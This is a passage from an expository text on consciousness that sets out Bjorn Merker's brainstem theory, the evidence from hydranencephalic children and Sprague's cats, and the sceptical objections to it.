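In 2007 the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker defended an updated version. An animal has to decide what to approach or avoid, what to do about it and which of its needs comes first, and each decision depends on the others. Merker argues that structures in the upper brainstem, including the superior colliculus, combine these decisions in a single model of the body and its surroundings. He considers this model the basic form of consciousness, to which the cortex adds richer content.

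Part of Merker's evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who lose most of the cortex before birth. Some of them smile and laugh, turn towards sounds and prefer familiar people or pieces of music. A few patches of cortex often survive, but these do not easily explain the behaviour because, according to Merker, the children often respond better to sounds than to sights, even though the surviving patches are more often visual than auditory.

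In 1966 James Sprague reported that cats stopped responding to anything on one side after losing much of the visual cortex in the opposite half of the brain. When he then removed the superior colliculus from the undamaged half, the cats began to turn towards objects on their blind side again. The second injury seems to relieve the remaining colliculus of excessive inhibition. Later work traced some of that inhibition to the substantia nigra. So subcortical competition can determine whether an animal responds to an object.

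A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that it shows consciousness. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects that they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight, and Sprague's cats may have been in the same position. The children's responses are harder to dismiss because they are varied and seem emotional, but they could come from brainstem circuits that work without experience, and the children cannot describe what they feel. A brain that develops without most of its cortex may also use its brainstem differently from other brains.

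Merker's view also has to account for the masked-arrow experiments. One possible reply is that the arrow affects how the cortex and basal ganglia prepare a response without entering the brainstem's model of the surroundings. A bolder reply is that people do experience the arrow but cannot report it, because reporting requires the cortex. This would protect the theory from the experiments, but researchers could then no longer rely on people's reports, their main method for finding out what people are unaware of.

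Merker's theory places consciousness in a model that represents where things are, what the animal needs and what it might do. The basal ganglia influence that model partly by inhibiting the colliculus, but even if Merker is right, it does not follow that their output is a conscious content. His theory is also mainly about experience. A child who turns towards a familiar voice may well be hearing it consciously, but turning towards it does not show that the voice is available for reasoning or report.
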